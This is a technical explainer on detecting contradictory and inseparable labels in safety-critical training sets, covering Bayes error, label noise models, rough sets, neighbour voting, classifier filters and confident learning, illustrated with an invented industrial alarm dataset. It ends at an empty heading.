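# Detecting contradictory and inseparable labels in safety-critical training sets

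## What does it mean for labels to conflict or for classes to be inseparable?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate email. Engineers usually build one by training it on a set of examples, the training set. Each example pairs an input with a label, the class that a person, a rule or a later event assigned to it. The input consists of features, the recorded facts available to the classifier. *Learning to Annotate Delayed and False AEB Events* (Hao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of about 100,000 emergency-braking events at the carmaker Li Auto. Its features include the positions and speeds of the car and of up to 32 nearby objects. Its labels are "true trigger" (the car braked in time for a real threat), "false trigger" (there was no threat) and "delayed trigger" (the car braked too late).

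A trained classifier normally computes a probability for each class. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes the usual method. The model computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, giving probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability becomes the prediction.

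All this works best when the input determines the label, which it does not always do. In an invented set of 1,000 alarm records from an industrial plant, 100 records have identical recorded inputs, but 60 of them are labeled "safe" and 40 "dangerous". No other records conflict. The labels of these 100 records, which we will call the alarm block, are contradictory, meaning that they differ although the classifier's input is the same.

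Suppose a training set contains a block of 100 identical inputs, 40 labelled dangerous and 60 labelled safe. A classifier gives identical inputs identical outputs, so no model, however large or well trained, can match all 100 labels. Calling the whole block safe contradicts 40 of them, and calling it dangerous contradicts 60. Training usually minimises the sum of the negative log probabilities the model gives the recorded labels. If the model gives the block a probability q of danger, that sum is −40 log q − 60 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.4. The model therefore tends to learn the proportion of dangerous labels in the block, whatever caused the labels to disagree.

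### Causes and remedies

Several quite different histories could lie behind the same 60 and 40.

| Cause | What may have happened in the alarm block | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | All 100 alarms were harmless, and tired reviewers marked 40 as dangerous | Review the records and relabel them; retrain the reviewers |
| Ambiguous labelling rule | The guideline did not cover alarms during maintenance, so reviewers improvised | Rewrite the rule and label again under it |
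| Reviewers who disagree | Reviewers had the same facts and the same rule but different ideas of acceptable risk | Settle the standard by policy, or keep the spread of opinion as a soft label (probabilities over the classes instead of one class) |
| Missing feature | Reviewers knew whether a valve was open, but the record has no field for it | Add the field to the input |
| Random outcome | The label records whether a fire followed, and the same measurable conditions led to fire 40 times in 100 | Keep the probability, and abstain (pass the case to a person or a safe default) where the risk warrants it |

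Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, arrive at a similar list from a review of 132 publications and ten interviews with members of annotation teams. Their list includes error, where an annotator does not follow the instructions; ambiguity, where the instructions do not settle the answer; and impossibility, where the data do not settle it. They add subjectivity and the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI model filling in for people in a task meant to record human preferences. Managers often mistake one cause for another. Harvey and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although low agreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or insufficient data, which would have affected new annotators too.

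Disagreement between reviewers is the hardest cause to classify because it overlaps with both error and ambiguity. Contradictory labels can even come from one person. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reports a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Asking the same people again later may help separate slips from settled views, but few teams do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found such a check in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research.

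Annotators' settled views do seem to contribute to label conflict. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) judged labels against each annotator's own self-evaluation and found that disagreement mainly reflected stable tendencies of individual annotators rather than item difficulty. More data would not resolve that kind of conflict. When the standard was a shared consensus instead, the paper found ambiguous items roughly nine times more likely to be mislabeled. That figure needs some caution because the measure of ambiguity itself came from the annotation patterns.

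Sources also disagree about the remedy for subjectivity. Harvey and colleagues suggest the same repairs as for ambiguity, namely better instructions and a refined labelling scheme. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) holds that genuine variation in human judgement should not be eliminated. The right remedy depends largely on what the label is for. A plant can set a policy on how much smoke counts as dangerous and have its reviewers apply it, but no policy can decide whether a particular person finds a remark offensive.

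A missing feature and a random outcome look alike in the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) classes both as aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data one collects. In one of its examples, blanking out part of a handwritten number leaves 41 and 11 equally plausible. More images with the same part blanked out would only add identical inputs with different labels. Restoring the lost pixels would settle which number it is, but no added feature would settle a truly random outcome. For the alarm block, it therefore matters whether anyone could have measured the deciding fact. A team can test this by adding a candidate field and checking whether it separates the 60 from the 40.

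Features are often lost before anyone assigns a label. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees ran a project in which crowdworkers judged the clarity of websites' terms of service. He had to choose between leaving HTML code in the text, which made it harder to read, and removing it, which risked losing bold type and font sizes. If reviewers saw the formatted page but the classifier received only the stripped text, two documents that were correctly given different labels could become identical inputs.

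### Overlap, noise and the Bayes error

P(y | x) is the probability that the correct class is y, given the input x. Class overlap is a region of inputs where more than one class has a real chance of being correct. Classes are inseparable if no model can fully tell them apart using the recorded inputs, even with unlimited data.

The Bayes error measures inseparability as the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach with the given inputs. For two classes, it equals the average over all inputs of the smaller of P(y = 1 | x) and 1 − P(y = 1 | x) (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*). Suppose that every label in the alarm block is correct, that the true probability of danger there is 0.4, and that the other 900 records involve no uncertainty. The block makes up a tenth of the data, so the Bayes error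 is 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. The 0.4 is an estimate from 100 records, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

That calculation took the labels at face value. To allow for wrong ones, researchers use a noise model, written P(recorded label | input, true label): the probability of each recorded label for an example with a given input and a given true class. For the alarm block, let p be the true probability of danger, a the chance that a safe alarm goes into the records as dangerous, and b the chance that a dangerous alarm goes in as safe. The expected share of "dangerous" labels is then

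p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Many combinations of p, a and b give 0.4. The classes may really overlap and the labels be perfect (p = 0.4, a = b = 0). All 100 alarms may be harmless, with reviewers marking 40 as dangerous (p = 0, a = 0.4), or all may be dangerous, with reviewers missing 60 (p = 1, b = 0.6). Overlap and labelling error can also occur together (p = 0.2, a = 0.25, b = 0). The Bayes error against the true classes is 4% for overlap with perfect labels, 2% for the mixture and zero for the other two. The label counts alone are not enough to determine which case holds.

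Ushio and colleagues give a general example in which they draw inputs from two distributions that do not overlap, then flip each label with a fixed probability. The true classes are perfectly separable, but the recorded labels behave exactly as they would if the classes overlapped.

Disagreement between people is not a safe substitute for P(y | x) either. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of tiny photographs whose labels mostly reflect what the larger originals showed. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, around 50 people labelled each shrunken image. Ushio and colleagues point out that the Bayes error estimated from these later labels exceeds the error rate an image classifier achieved on the original labels, which would be impossible for a true lower limit. The small images were harder for people to classify than for the model, so human disagreement overstated the overlap between classes.

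### Three kinds of label noise

Label noise refers to the wrong labels in a dataset as a whole, described by how often each true class is recorded as another. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives formulas that distinguish three kinds of label noise by what the error rate depends on.

With random noise, every label has the same chance δ of being wrong, regardless of the example or its true class. If there are K classes, each wrong class has a chance of δ/(K − 1). A reviewer who occasionally hits the wrong key produces this kind of noise.

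Class-dependent noise varies with the true class but not with the individual example. A table with one row per true class and one column per recorded class describes it completely. The usual example is crowdworkers confusing two similar-looking kinds of animal in photographs.

Input-dependent noise also varies with the example. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) notes that a blurry X-ray is more likely to receive a wrong label than a clear one. It also requires that a + b, in the notation above, stay below 1 at every input. Under that condition, a "dangerous" label is still evidence of danger. At a + b = 1, the recorded label carries no information about the true class.

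Input-dependent noise is the most realistic kind and the most difficult to model. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that most existing algorithms assumed that noise does not depend on the input. That assumption can fail badly in security data. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (Croft, Babar and Chen, 2022) examined source files from 22 releases of Firefox. A file with an undiscovered flaw goes into such a data set as clean, so the chance of a wrong label depends on how long its kind of flaw stays hidden. Buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, stayed hidden for 209 days on average, while failures to check input properly stayed hidden for 26 days.

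### When the classifier guards against harm

In safety work the dangerous class is often rare, so even a low rate of wrong labels can leave a large share of it mislabelled. In Hao and colleagues' braking data, true triggers outnumber false ones by about 50 to 1, and delayed ones by the same ratio. Experts label the rare events almost perfectly, but around 1% of the events recorded as true triggers are really false or delayed. In 100,000 events, that makes about 960 wrong labels, against about 3,850 events correctly recorded as false or delayed, so about one in five of the events that engineers most need to find is in the wrong class. Hao and colleagues argue that training on these wrong labels pushes the model towards the majority answer even when a trigger is really false or delayed. The Firefox data are even more imbalanced. Croft and colleagues counted 443 reported vulnerabilities across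 211,658 files, then found 1,341 that had gone undetected at the time and 474 that developers had fixed without announcing them.

Some errors are also worse than others. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate this with a table for medical diagnosis, in which missing a disease has a loss of 10, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and declining to answer has a loss of 0.5. Suppose the same losses apply to the alarm block and the 40 danger labels are correct. Calling an alarm safe then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, calling it dangerous has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and passing it to a person has a loss of 0.5. "Safe" is therefore the worst answer, even though it is the most probable class. Relabelling the whole block as "safe" to match the majority would remove the contradiction but train the classifier to give that answer.

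Rarity also makes wrong labels harder to find. Many detection methods train a model and flag the examples whose recorded label gets a low probability. A model trained on few dangerous cases tends to give a low probability to all of their labels, including the correct ones. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George et al., 2025) demonstrates this on 100 artificial points, a tenth of them in the minority class, after flipping five labels in each class. The uncalibrated detector rated every minority example as suspect. In a second test, simple keyword rules supplied the labels for a collection of text messages, about 90% of them legitimate. The five messages the detector rated most suspect were all labeled "spam", and three of those labels were correct.

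Calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, reduced the problem. With it, the detector's top suspects included spam that the keyword rules had recorded as legitimate. But even after calibration, a correct "dangerous" label on an alarm unlike any other in the set can look like a reviewer's mistake. A team that automatically deletes its top suspects or flips their labels may lose its only example of that danger.

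## How are direct contradictions found and counted?

The simplest check uses a program, without a model, to group records with identical inputs and compare the labels in each group. A deterministic classifier gives every record in a group the same answer, so if a group has n records and its most common label occurs m times, the classifier makes at least n − m errors on that group. In the alarm block, n is 100 and m is 60, so the minimum is 40 errors. Summing n − m over all groups gives the minimum for the whole training set. No other records conflict among the 1,000 alarm records, so their minimum is also 40, or 4%. These errors are counted against the recorded labels, some of which may be wrong.

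### Exact matches

The comparison has to cover exactly what the classifier receives. A serial number left in the data makes every record unique, and a label left in stops copies with different labels from matching. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, found the second problem in a collection of program code with security flaws. Each function in the collection begins with a tag for its type of weakness. With the tags in place, an exact comparison found 1,593 duplicates among 6,776 training samples. Without them it found 1,858. The extra 265 come from code that appears under more than one tag. The collection merges two older ones, which sometimes label the same code differently because the official database of flaws changed in the time between their creation. Yadav and Wilson point out that such a conflict need not involve a wrong label, since the classes may not be mutually exclusive.

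The labelling procedure can also create contradictions. *Direction for Detection*, a 2024 survey of automated vulnerability detection, describes functions that developers changed twice for security reasons. The version between the two changes appears in the data twice, labelled once as repaired by the first change and once as vulnerable before the second. If the second change fixed a flaw already present in that version, "vulnerable" is the correct label.

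A program can find duplicate images by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each file's contents. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) reports 51 duplicate pairs found this way in the training part of ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Of these pairs, 43 had conflicting labels. A matching hash doesn't show why the labels conflict, so someone still has to look at the pictures.

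Teams often delete duplicates early, which can remove the evidence of a contradiction, so it is better to count the labels first. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) kept only the first copy of each repeated prompt in AEGIS, a public dataset for training guard models (classifiers that judge whether a prompt or an AI system's answer is safe). The same rule would reduce the alarm block to one record, labelled safe or dangerous depending on which copy came first in the file.

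The count should also include contradictions between training and test data. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) found that, in five datasets for detecting misinformation, models correctly classified about 99% of the test posts that duplicated training posts, which inflates their scores. A copy with a different label can lower scores instead, because a model that has learned the training label gets the test post wrong.

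### Rough sets

Rough set theory, which Zdzisław Pawlak introduced in 1982, uses this grouping to describe in general what the inputs can and cannot determine. *Rough set approach to knowledge-based decision support* (Pawlak, 1997) illustrates it with six stores. The inputs are the empowerment of the sales staff, the quality of the merchandise and whether the location has heavy traffic, and the label is profit or loss. Stores 2 and 3 are what Pawlak calls indiscernible, because all three of their inputs are the same, but one made a profit and the other a loss.

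| Term | Meaning | Stores, for the class "profit" | Alarm records, for the class "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower approximation | All records in groups where every label is the class | Stores 1 and 6 | The dangerous records outside the alarm block |
| Upper approximation | All records in groups where at least one label is the class | Stores 1, 2, 3 and 6 | The same records plus all 100 in the block |
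| Boundary region | The upper approximation minus the lower | Stores 2 and 3 | The 100 records in the block |
| Quality of classification | The share of all records that lie outside the boundary of every class | 4/6, or about 0.67 | 900/1,000, or 0.9 |

Unlike the n − m count, the quality of classification does not depend on the proportions of labels within a mixed group. If the alarm block held 99 safe labels and one dangerous one, the quality would still be 0.9, but the minimum number of training errors would fall from 40 to 1. A team looking for rare dangers may prefer the boundary region, since a single dangerous label puts an otherwise safe group there. Pawlak's rough membership does measure the proportions. It is the share of a record's group that belongs to the class, which is 0.4 for "dangerous" in the alarm block.

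Rough set methods keep conflicting records instead of deleting them. In *Rough Sets*, Pawlak, Grzymala-Busse and colleagues (1995) derive "certain" rules from the lower approximation and "possible" rules from the upper one. An alarm in the block would then match possible rules for both "safe" and "dangerous", and a plant could send such cases to a person. In *Rough Set Theory with Applications to Data Mining*, Grzymala-Busse adds that conflicting cases usually mean some attributes are missing, but he gives no count to support "usually".

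### Near-duplicates and neighbour votes

Exact matching misses contradictions between inputs that differ trivially, as when one sensor reads 81.2 degrees and another 81.3. Rounding the measurements catches some of these cases. For pictures, a perceptual hash gives similar codes to images that look alike. Liu, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Dataset Construction (ADC)*, treated two images as near-duplicates when their codes differed in fewer than three positions. They collected about a million clothing photographs from a search engine and used each query, such as "white cotton fisherman sweater", as the label. Before cleaning, 64% of the images appeared under more than one query, so one picture could carry several labels.

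Conflicting labels on near-duplicates are weaker evidence of a contradiction than conflicting labels on exact copies, because the small difference between the texts may explain the different labels. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), which merged several hate-speech datasets, filtered out label disagreements on exact duplicates but found similar sentences harder to handle for this reason.

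Nearest-neighbour voting extends the comparison to every record. The program finds the k most similar records and checks whether their labels agree with the record's own. As early as 1972, Wilson used three neighbours and kept only the examples that their vote classified correctly. (Neighbour labels can also help estimate the Bayes error.)

SimiFeat, a modern version from *A Good Representation Detects Noisy Labels* (2021), replaces the raw input with an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained model computes so that similar inputs get similar lists. It then finds the ten nearest neighbours. One variant flags a label that differs from the neighbours' commonest label. The other gives each label a score:

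score = (share of neighbours with the same label) ÷ √(sum of the squared shares of all labels)

If an example has six neighbours labelled safe and four labelled dangerous, the label "safe" scores 0.6/√0.52, or 0.83, and "dangerous" scores 0.55. The method estimates how many labels in each class are wrong and uses that estimate to set the class's threshold. It assumes that close neighbours usually share a true class.

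In the alarm block, every record has 99 equally close neighbours. If the program picks ten of them at random for each record and takes a simple vote, it will flag about 26 of the 40 dangerous labels and about 10 of the 60 safe ones, not counting five-five ties. Which labels it flags depends only on chance, so the vote adds nothing to the count of 60 and 40. Voting is more useful where the inputs vary.

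Researchers usually report results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong labels that the method flags) and reaches 1 when both are perfect. The score depends heavily on the embedding. On the same CIFAR-10 labels, *A Good Representation Detects Noisy Labels* reports scores from about 0.60 to 0.98. Real errors are harder to detect. On 20,000 of the clothing photographs, which people had checked, Liu and colleagues measured 0.57 for SimiFeat, 0.44 for confident learning, a method based on a trained model's probabilities, and 0.40 for an older neighbour method. Zhaowei Zhu and Yang Liu, who worked on that comparison, also developed SimiFeat.

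Neighbour votes perform worst where wrong labels are rare. Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, applied SimiFeat to a corrected version of VOC2012, a set of photographs with 43,294 labelled boxes around objects. Depending on the embedding, it flagged between 1,794 and 4,671 boxes. The researchers inspected the flagged boxes by hand and found 63 real errors across all five embeddings. The longest list contained 48 of these errors, so about 99% of its flags were false alarms, mostly on objects that were partly hidden or cut off. When the researchers randomly changed 40% of the labels, the F1 score rose to about 0.95. High scores on heavily corrupted data are therefore weak evidence that the method will work well on a training set that someone has already cleaned.

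Using several embeddings can expose more labelling errors than using one. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, the best single embedding exposed 655 mislabelled boxes, while all five together exposed 1,195. Of those 655, 589 came from the class "Don't Care", which covers unlabelled or ambiguous regions, so many of them may be due more to the vague class than to careless labelling.

### When similar inputs mean opposite things

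An embedding can also place two inputs close together even when they differ in the one detail that matters. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared two long sentences that differed by only two words, both saying that extra funding might be available. Their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way, was 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) used a different embedding and also found a high similarity between a correct answer and its negation.

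*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem to measuring similarity mainly by topic. This suits some tasks. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails*, for example, sorts prompts by topic of harm and notes that contradictory statements probably belong in the same category. In a plant's log, however, "gas detected in the pump room" and "no gas detected in the pump room" need different labels, and a vote that treats them as neighbours could report two correct labels as a conflict.

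An embedding may encode a negation even when the negation barely changes the similarity score. In models that embed both text and images, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved a phrase's embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. If both embeddings have length 1, their cosine similarity is still 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. A classifier trained on the embeddings might therefore separate inputs that score as nearly identical. Before relying on neighbour votes, a team can reverse the deciding detail in some records and check whether each altered copy still counts as a close neighbour of the original.

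### Classifier filters

Another early approach replaced the neighbours with trained classifiers. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011, first published in 1999), Brodley and Friedl split the training set into four parts and trained a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier, each on the same three parts. Each classifier then predicted the labels in the remaining part. A majority filter discards a record if at least two of the three predictions differ from its label, while a consensus filter discards it only if all three do.

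Suppose each of three classifiers independently rejects 20% of the correct labels and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. The majority filter then discards 10.4% of the correct labels and keeps 10.4% of the wrong ones. The consensus filter discards only 0.8% of the correct labels but keeps 48.8% of the wrong ones, because it keeps a record if even one classifier accepts the label.

Brodley and Friedl tested this on satellite records of land cover, after swapping some labels between classes that experts considered easy to confuse. At one noise level, each label in those classes had a 40% chance of changing, which corrupted 29% of the whole training set.

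| Filter | Correct labels discarded, 5% setting | Wrong labels kept, 5% setting | Correct labels discarded, 40% setting | Wrong labels kept, 40% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour classifier alone | 18% | 7% | 31% | 42% |
| Majority | 16% | 5% | 29% | 37% |
| Consensus | 6% | 14% | 10% | 66% |

If three classifiers each rejected 31% of correct labels and their errors were independent, all three would reject the same correct label about 3% of the time. The consensus filter rejected 10% of correct labels, probably because classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult records.

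At the 40% setting, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the unfiltered data reached 67.3% accuracy. Consensus filtering raised this to 72.9% and majority filtering to 75.0%, so keeping wrong labels did more harm on these data than discarding correct ones. Brodley and Friedl recommend majority filters when data are plentiful and consensus filters when they are scarce.

Brodley and Friedl's fire data show that a gain in accuracy can be misleading. Each record was one day in an Australian bush region, labelled 1 for no fire or 2 to 8 for increasingly severe fires. With no added noise, the majority filter cut the number of training days with a fire from 972 to an average of 49 and removed almost every example of the most severe class. Yet the accuracy of a decision tree rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, because about 70% of the days had no fire and the tree trained on the filtered data learned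 to predict no fire. Brodley and Friedl suspected that the features could not separate the severity classes or that the labels were too subjective, but neither problem would justify deleting the days with fires.

The same mistake is likely in the alarm block. If a decision tree were trained on three quarters of the data, the block's safe labels would normally outnumber its dangerous ones in the training data, so the tree would predict "safe" for the whole block and all 40 dangerous labels would be marked as errors.

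Developers still use such filters. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes using a language model to check the safety label and harm category of each sample in a guard model's training data, and removing samples where the model's classification differed. An outside model has not learned the dataset's mistakes, but filtering with only one model can also remove correctly labelled attacks that it fails to recognise.

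### Wrong labels without a conflict

Counting contradictions cannot find a wrong label on an input that has no match. An alarm record with unique input values forms a group of one, so n − m is zero and the record counts towards the quality of classification even if its label is wrong. The quality of 0.9 for the alarm records therefore does not mean that 90% of the labels are correct.

Neighbour voting checks the label of a rare alarm against the ten nearest records, which may have little in common with it. With two classes and ten neighbours, a class of five or fewer records loses every vote, because each member has at most four neighbours from its own class and at least six from the other. Correct labels on the rarest dangers then look wrong. A consensus filter is more likely to keep these records, provided that at least one of its classifiers can learn them.

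Errors that repeat across a whole group are even harder to detect. If reviewers had marked all 100 alarms in the block as safe, including 40 dangerous ones, n − m would be zero, the quality of classification would be 1 and all neighbours would have the same label. Sieberichs and colleagues saw a milder form of this on CIFAR-10. When they gave every mislabelled image in a class the same wrong label, detection began to deteriorate at higher noise rates because identical errors filled the same neighbourhoods. Testing on held-out records does not help if they were labelled by the same procedure. Brodley and Friedl warn that high accuracy may then mean only that the model has learned the systematic error. To find such errors, a team needs labels from an independent source, such as a new review of randomly chosen records that includes groups whose labels are all the same.

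## How does confident learning find wrong labels?

A record with unique inputs has no copy to contradict it, but a model trained on the rest of the data can still estimate how likely the record's label is. Confident learning uses such estimates to find wrong labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out the method for any number of classes in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released cleanlab, a free Python package that implements it. They extended a two-class method from *Learning with Confident Examples* (Northcutt, Wu and Chuang, 2017). The method needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities, not a set of verified labels. It first estimates how many labels are wrong, then selects which ones to flag.

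### From predictions to a count of errors

A model may memorise the labels it trains on and so give even a wrong label a high probability. Confident learning therefore uses out-of-sample predictions, which come from a model that never trained on the record. Cross-validation is the usual way to get them. It uses the same four-part split as Brodley and Friedl's filters and holds out each part in turn until every record has a prediction.

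This takes four extra training runs. Using a model already trained on other data avoids these runs, and Northcutt and colleagues used one to check over a million web images in three minutes on a laptop. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes a newer audit that examines only the finished model and separates right from wrong labels nearly as well on most of the image sets it was tested on.

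The probability that the model gives to a record's own label is the record's self-confidence. The method averages it over all records with the same label to get a threshold for each class:

t_j = average of p(j; x) over the records labelled j

Here p(j; x) is the predicted probability of label j for record x. Using a separate threshold for each label helps with rare classes. Suppose a model has seen so few dangerous alarms that it gives even typical ones a probability of only 0.35 for "dangerous" and 0.65 for "safe". A rule that flags every label that differs from the model's top prediction would flag them all. But if the threshold for "safe" is 0.95, confident learning does not count these alarms as mislabelled, because 0.65 is below the threshold.

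A record confidently belongs to class j if its probability for j is at least t_j. If it reaches several thresholds, the method picks the most probable of those classes. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out. The results go into a count matrix, which Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint:

C[i][j] = number of records labelled i that confidently belong to class j

Take eight invented alarm records, separate from the alarm block:

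| Record | Recorded label | Probability of "safe" | Probability of "dangerous" | Confident class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | 0.95 | 0.05 | Safe |
| B | Safe | 0.90 | 0.10 | Safe |
| C | Safe | 0.85 | 0.15 | Safe |
| D | Safe | 0.10 | 0.90 | Dangerous |
| E | Dangerous | 0.05 | 0.95 | Dangerous |
| F | Dangerous | 0.10 | 0.90 | Dangerous |
| G | Dangerous | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
| H | Dangerous | 0.90 | 0.10 | Safe |

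The threshold for "safe" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10)/4 = 0.70, and the threshold for "dangerous" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.45 + 0.10)/4 = 0.60. Of the four records labelled safe, three count as safe and one as dangerous. Of the four labelled dangerous, two count as dangerous, one counts as safe, and record G counts as neither because it reaches neither threshold.

The next step calibrates these counts into a joint distribution, the estimated share of all records with each combination of recorded and true label:

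Q[i][j] = (C[i][j] ÷ sum of row i of C) × (number of records labelled i ÷ number of all records)

This gives 1/3 × 4/8, or about 0.167, for alarms labelled dangerous that are really safe, and 1/4 × 4/8 = 0.125 for alarms labelled safe that are really dangerous. The two add up to an estimated 29% of labels being wrong, or 2.33 of the eight. The estimate is above 2 because calibration applies the error rate of the counted records to skipped records, such as G, that have the same label.

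### Choosing which labels to remove

The most direct rule flags every record whose confident class differs from its label, which here means D and H. The simple rule would also flag G, because the model's top prediction for G is "safe" by a narrow margin.

Two other rules use the joint distribution to decide how many labels to remove and then rank the records to decide which ones (n is the number of records in the whole set):

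- Pruning by class adds up the estimated errors among the records labelled i, which is n times the sum of Q[i][j] over all other classes j. It removes that many records from the class, starting with the lowest self-confidence.
- Pruning by noise rate treats each pair of classes separately. It removes n × Q[i][j] of the records labelled i, starting with those where p(j; x) exceeds p(i; x) by the most.

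With two classes, both rules rank the records in the same order because the two probabilities add up to 1. In the example, they remove D and H if the program rounds 1.33 down to 1. If it rounded up to 2, they would also remove G, even though the count matrix leaves it out.

The two rules can differ when there are more than two classes. Suppose the plant also uses the label "sensor fault", and two records are labeled "safe". The model gives the first record a probability of 0.30 for safe and 0.35 for each of the other labels. It gives the second 0.32 for safe, 0.66 for sensor fault and 0.02 for dangerous. Pruning by class would remove the first record before the second, although neither alternative label is clearly more likely. Pruning by noise rate would remove the second record first, because its margin is 0.34, compared with 0.05 for the first. A stricter variant removes only the records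 that both rules select.

Teams that review labels by hand may prefer a single ranked list. If they rank by raw self-confidence, many correct labels from a rare class can appear near the top. Chibane and colleagues describe a correction by Kuan and Mueller that first centres each class's confidences on zero, which makes the ranking more even across common and rare classes.

After removing the suspect records, Northcutt and colleagues train on the rest and weight each class. The weight is the share of records that truly belong to the class divided by the share that belong to it and are labelled correctly, both estimated from Q. For the dangerous class in the example, this is 0.458/0.333, or about 1.4. The weight compensates for the number of records the class lost, but it cannot replace examples of an unusual kind of danger if pruning has removed them all.

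### When does the method find every error?

Let a be the chance that a safe alarm is recorded as dangerous, and b the chance that a dangerous alarm is recorded as safe. Confident learning assumes class-dependent noise, which means that a is the same for every safe alarm and b is the same for every dangerous one. Under this assumption, Northcutt and colleagues prove that the count matrix finds exactly the wrong labels if two further conditions hold. First, each class must receive its own label more often than any other, and each label must be more likely for its own class than for any other. With two classes, it is enough that a and b are both below one half. Second, the predicted probabilities must be "ideal", meaning that for every record they equal the rates at which its true class receives each label.

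Suppose there are 100 safe and 100 dangerous alarms, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. An ideal model gives the label "dangerous" a probability of 0.8 for every truly dangerous alarm and 0.1 for every truly safe one. The 90 records labelled dangerous consist of 80 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, so

t_dangerous = (80 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/90 ≈ 0.72

The same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.77 for "safe". Every truly dangerous alarm has predicted probabilities of 0.8 for "dangerous" and 0.2 for "safe", so it reaches only the "dangerous" threshold. Every truly safe alarm has 0.1 for "dangerous" and 0.9 for "safe", so it reaches only the "safe" threshold. The matrix therefore flags all 30 wrong labels and none of the 170 correct ones.

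Real models are never this accurate, so a second theorem allows an error in every predicted probability. It requires that no error moves a probability across its threshold and that no record reaches two thresholds. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a dog is labeled "fox". The ideal probability for "dog" is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, so the prediction for "dog" can be up to 0.1 too low before the method misses the mistake. These requirements come close to assuming that the model already puts each record on the right side of each threshold, which a team cannot check without knowing the true labels.

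Even a perfect model fails the ideal condition when classes overlap, because the 2017 paper defines "ideal" as perfect probabilities and classes that do not overlap. Northcutt and colleagues add that, as far as they know, the noise rates cannot be estimated perfectly without this condition. At an input where the true probability of danger is p, a perfect model gives the label "dangerous" a probability of p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a, the same mixture as in the first section. The proof requires this probability to be 1 − b for every truly dangerous alarm and a for every truly safe one, but where the classes overlap, it lies between those values for both.

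If every label in the alarm block is correct, for example, the proof requires the model to give "dangerous" a probability of 1 for the 40 dangerous alarms and 0 for the 60 safe ones. No model can do that, because the inputs are identical. The second theorem does not cover this case either, because the probability for the dangerous alarms falls from 1 to 0.4, which crosses the threshold of 0.8 assumed below.

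The assumption about noise can also fail on its own, when the noise depends on the input. The two problems probably often occur together, though, because reviewers make more mistakes where the classes are hard to tell apart.

### The alarm block

Suppose the model gives every record in the block a probability of 0.4 for "dangerous" and 0.6 for "safe". Suppose also that the thresholds from the full set of 1,000 records are 0.8 for "dangerous" and 0.9 for "safe". No record in the block reaches either threshold, so the count matrix leaves out all 100. The simple rule, like the decision tree in the previous section, flags all 40 danger labels.

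Skipping the block is better if the alarms are truly ambiguous or the record lacks the fact that decided the label. But if tired reviewers marked 40 harmless alarms as dangerous, the count matrix leaves out all 40 errors.

The result also depends on the other 900 records, which keep the thresholds high because the model assigns higher probabilities to their labels. If the training set contained only the block, the average self-confidence would be 0.4 for "dangerous" and 0.6 for "safe". Every record would then reach both thresholds, and the method would choose "safe" as the more probable class and flag all 40 danger labels.

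Pruning by low self-confidence can remove danger labels from the block even when the matrix skips it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 records carry the label "dangerous", 40 in the block and 160 outside it. The matrix counts 152 of the 160 as dangerous and 8 as safe. Calibration scales these counts up to 200 records, which raises the estimate of wrong danger labels from 8 to 10. Pruning by class then removes the 10 danger labels with the lowest self-confidence. The 8 counted errors go first, because each has a self-confidence of at most 0.1. The other two come from the block, where danger labels have a self-confidence of 0.4, compared with at least 0.8 for the 152 records counted as dangerous.

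The program therefore removes two of them, and which two depends only on how it breaks ties. Pruning by noise rate does the same here. The more errors the method counts elsewhere in the class, the more danger labels it removes from the block, even though the block hasn't changed.

### Missiles and projectiles

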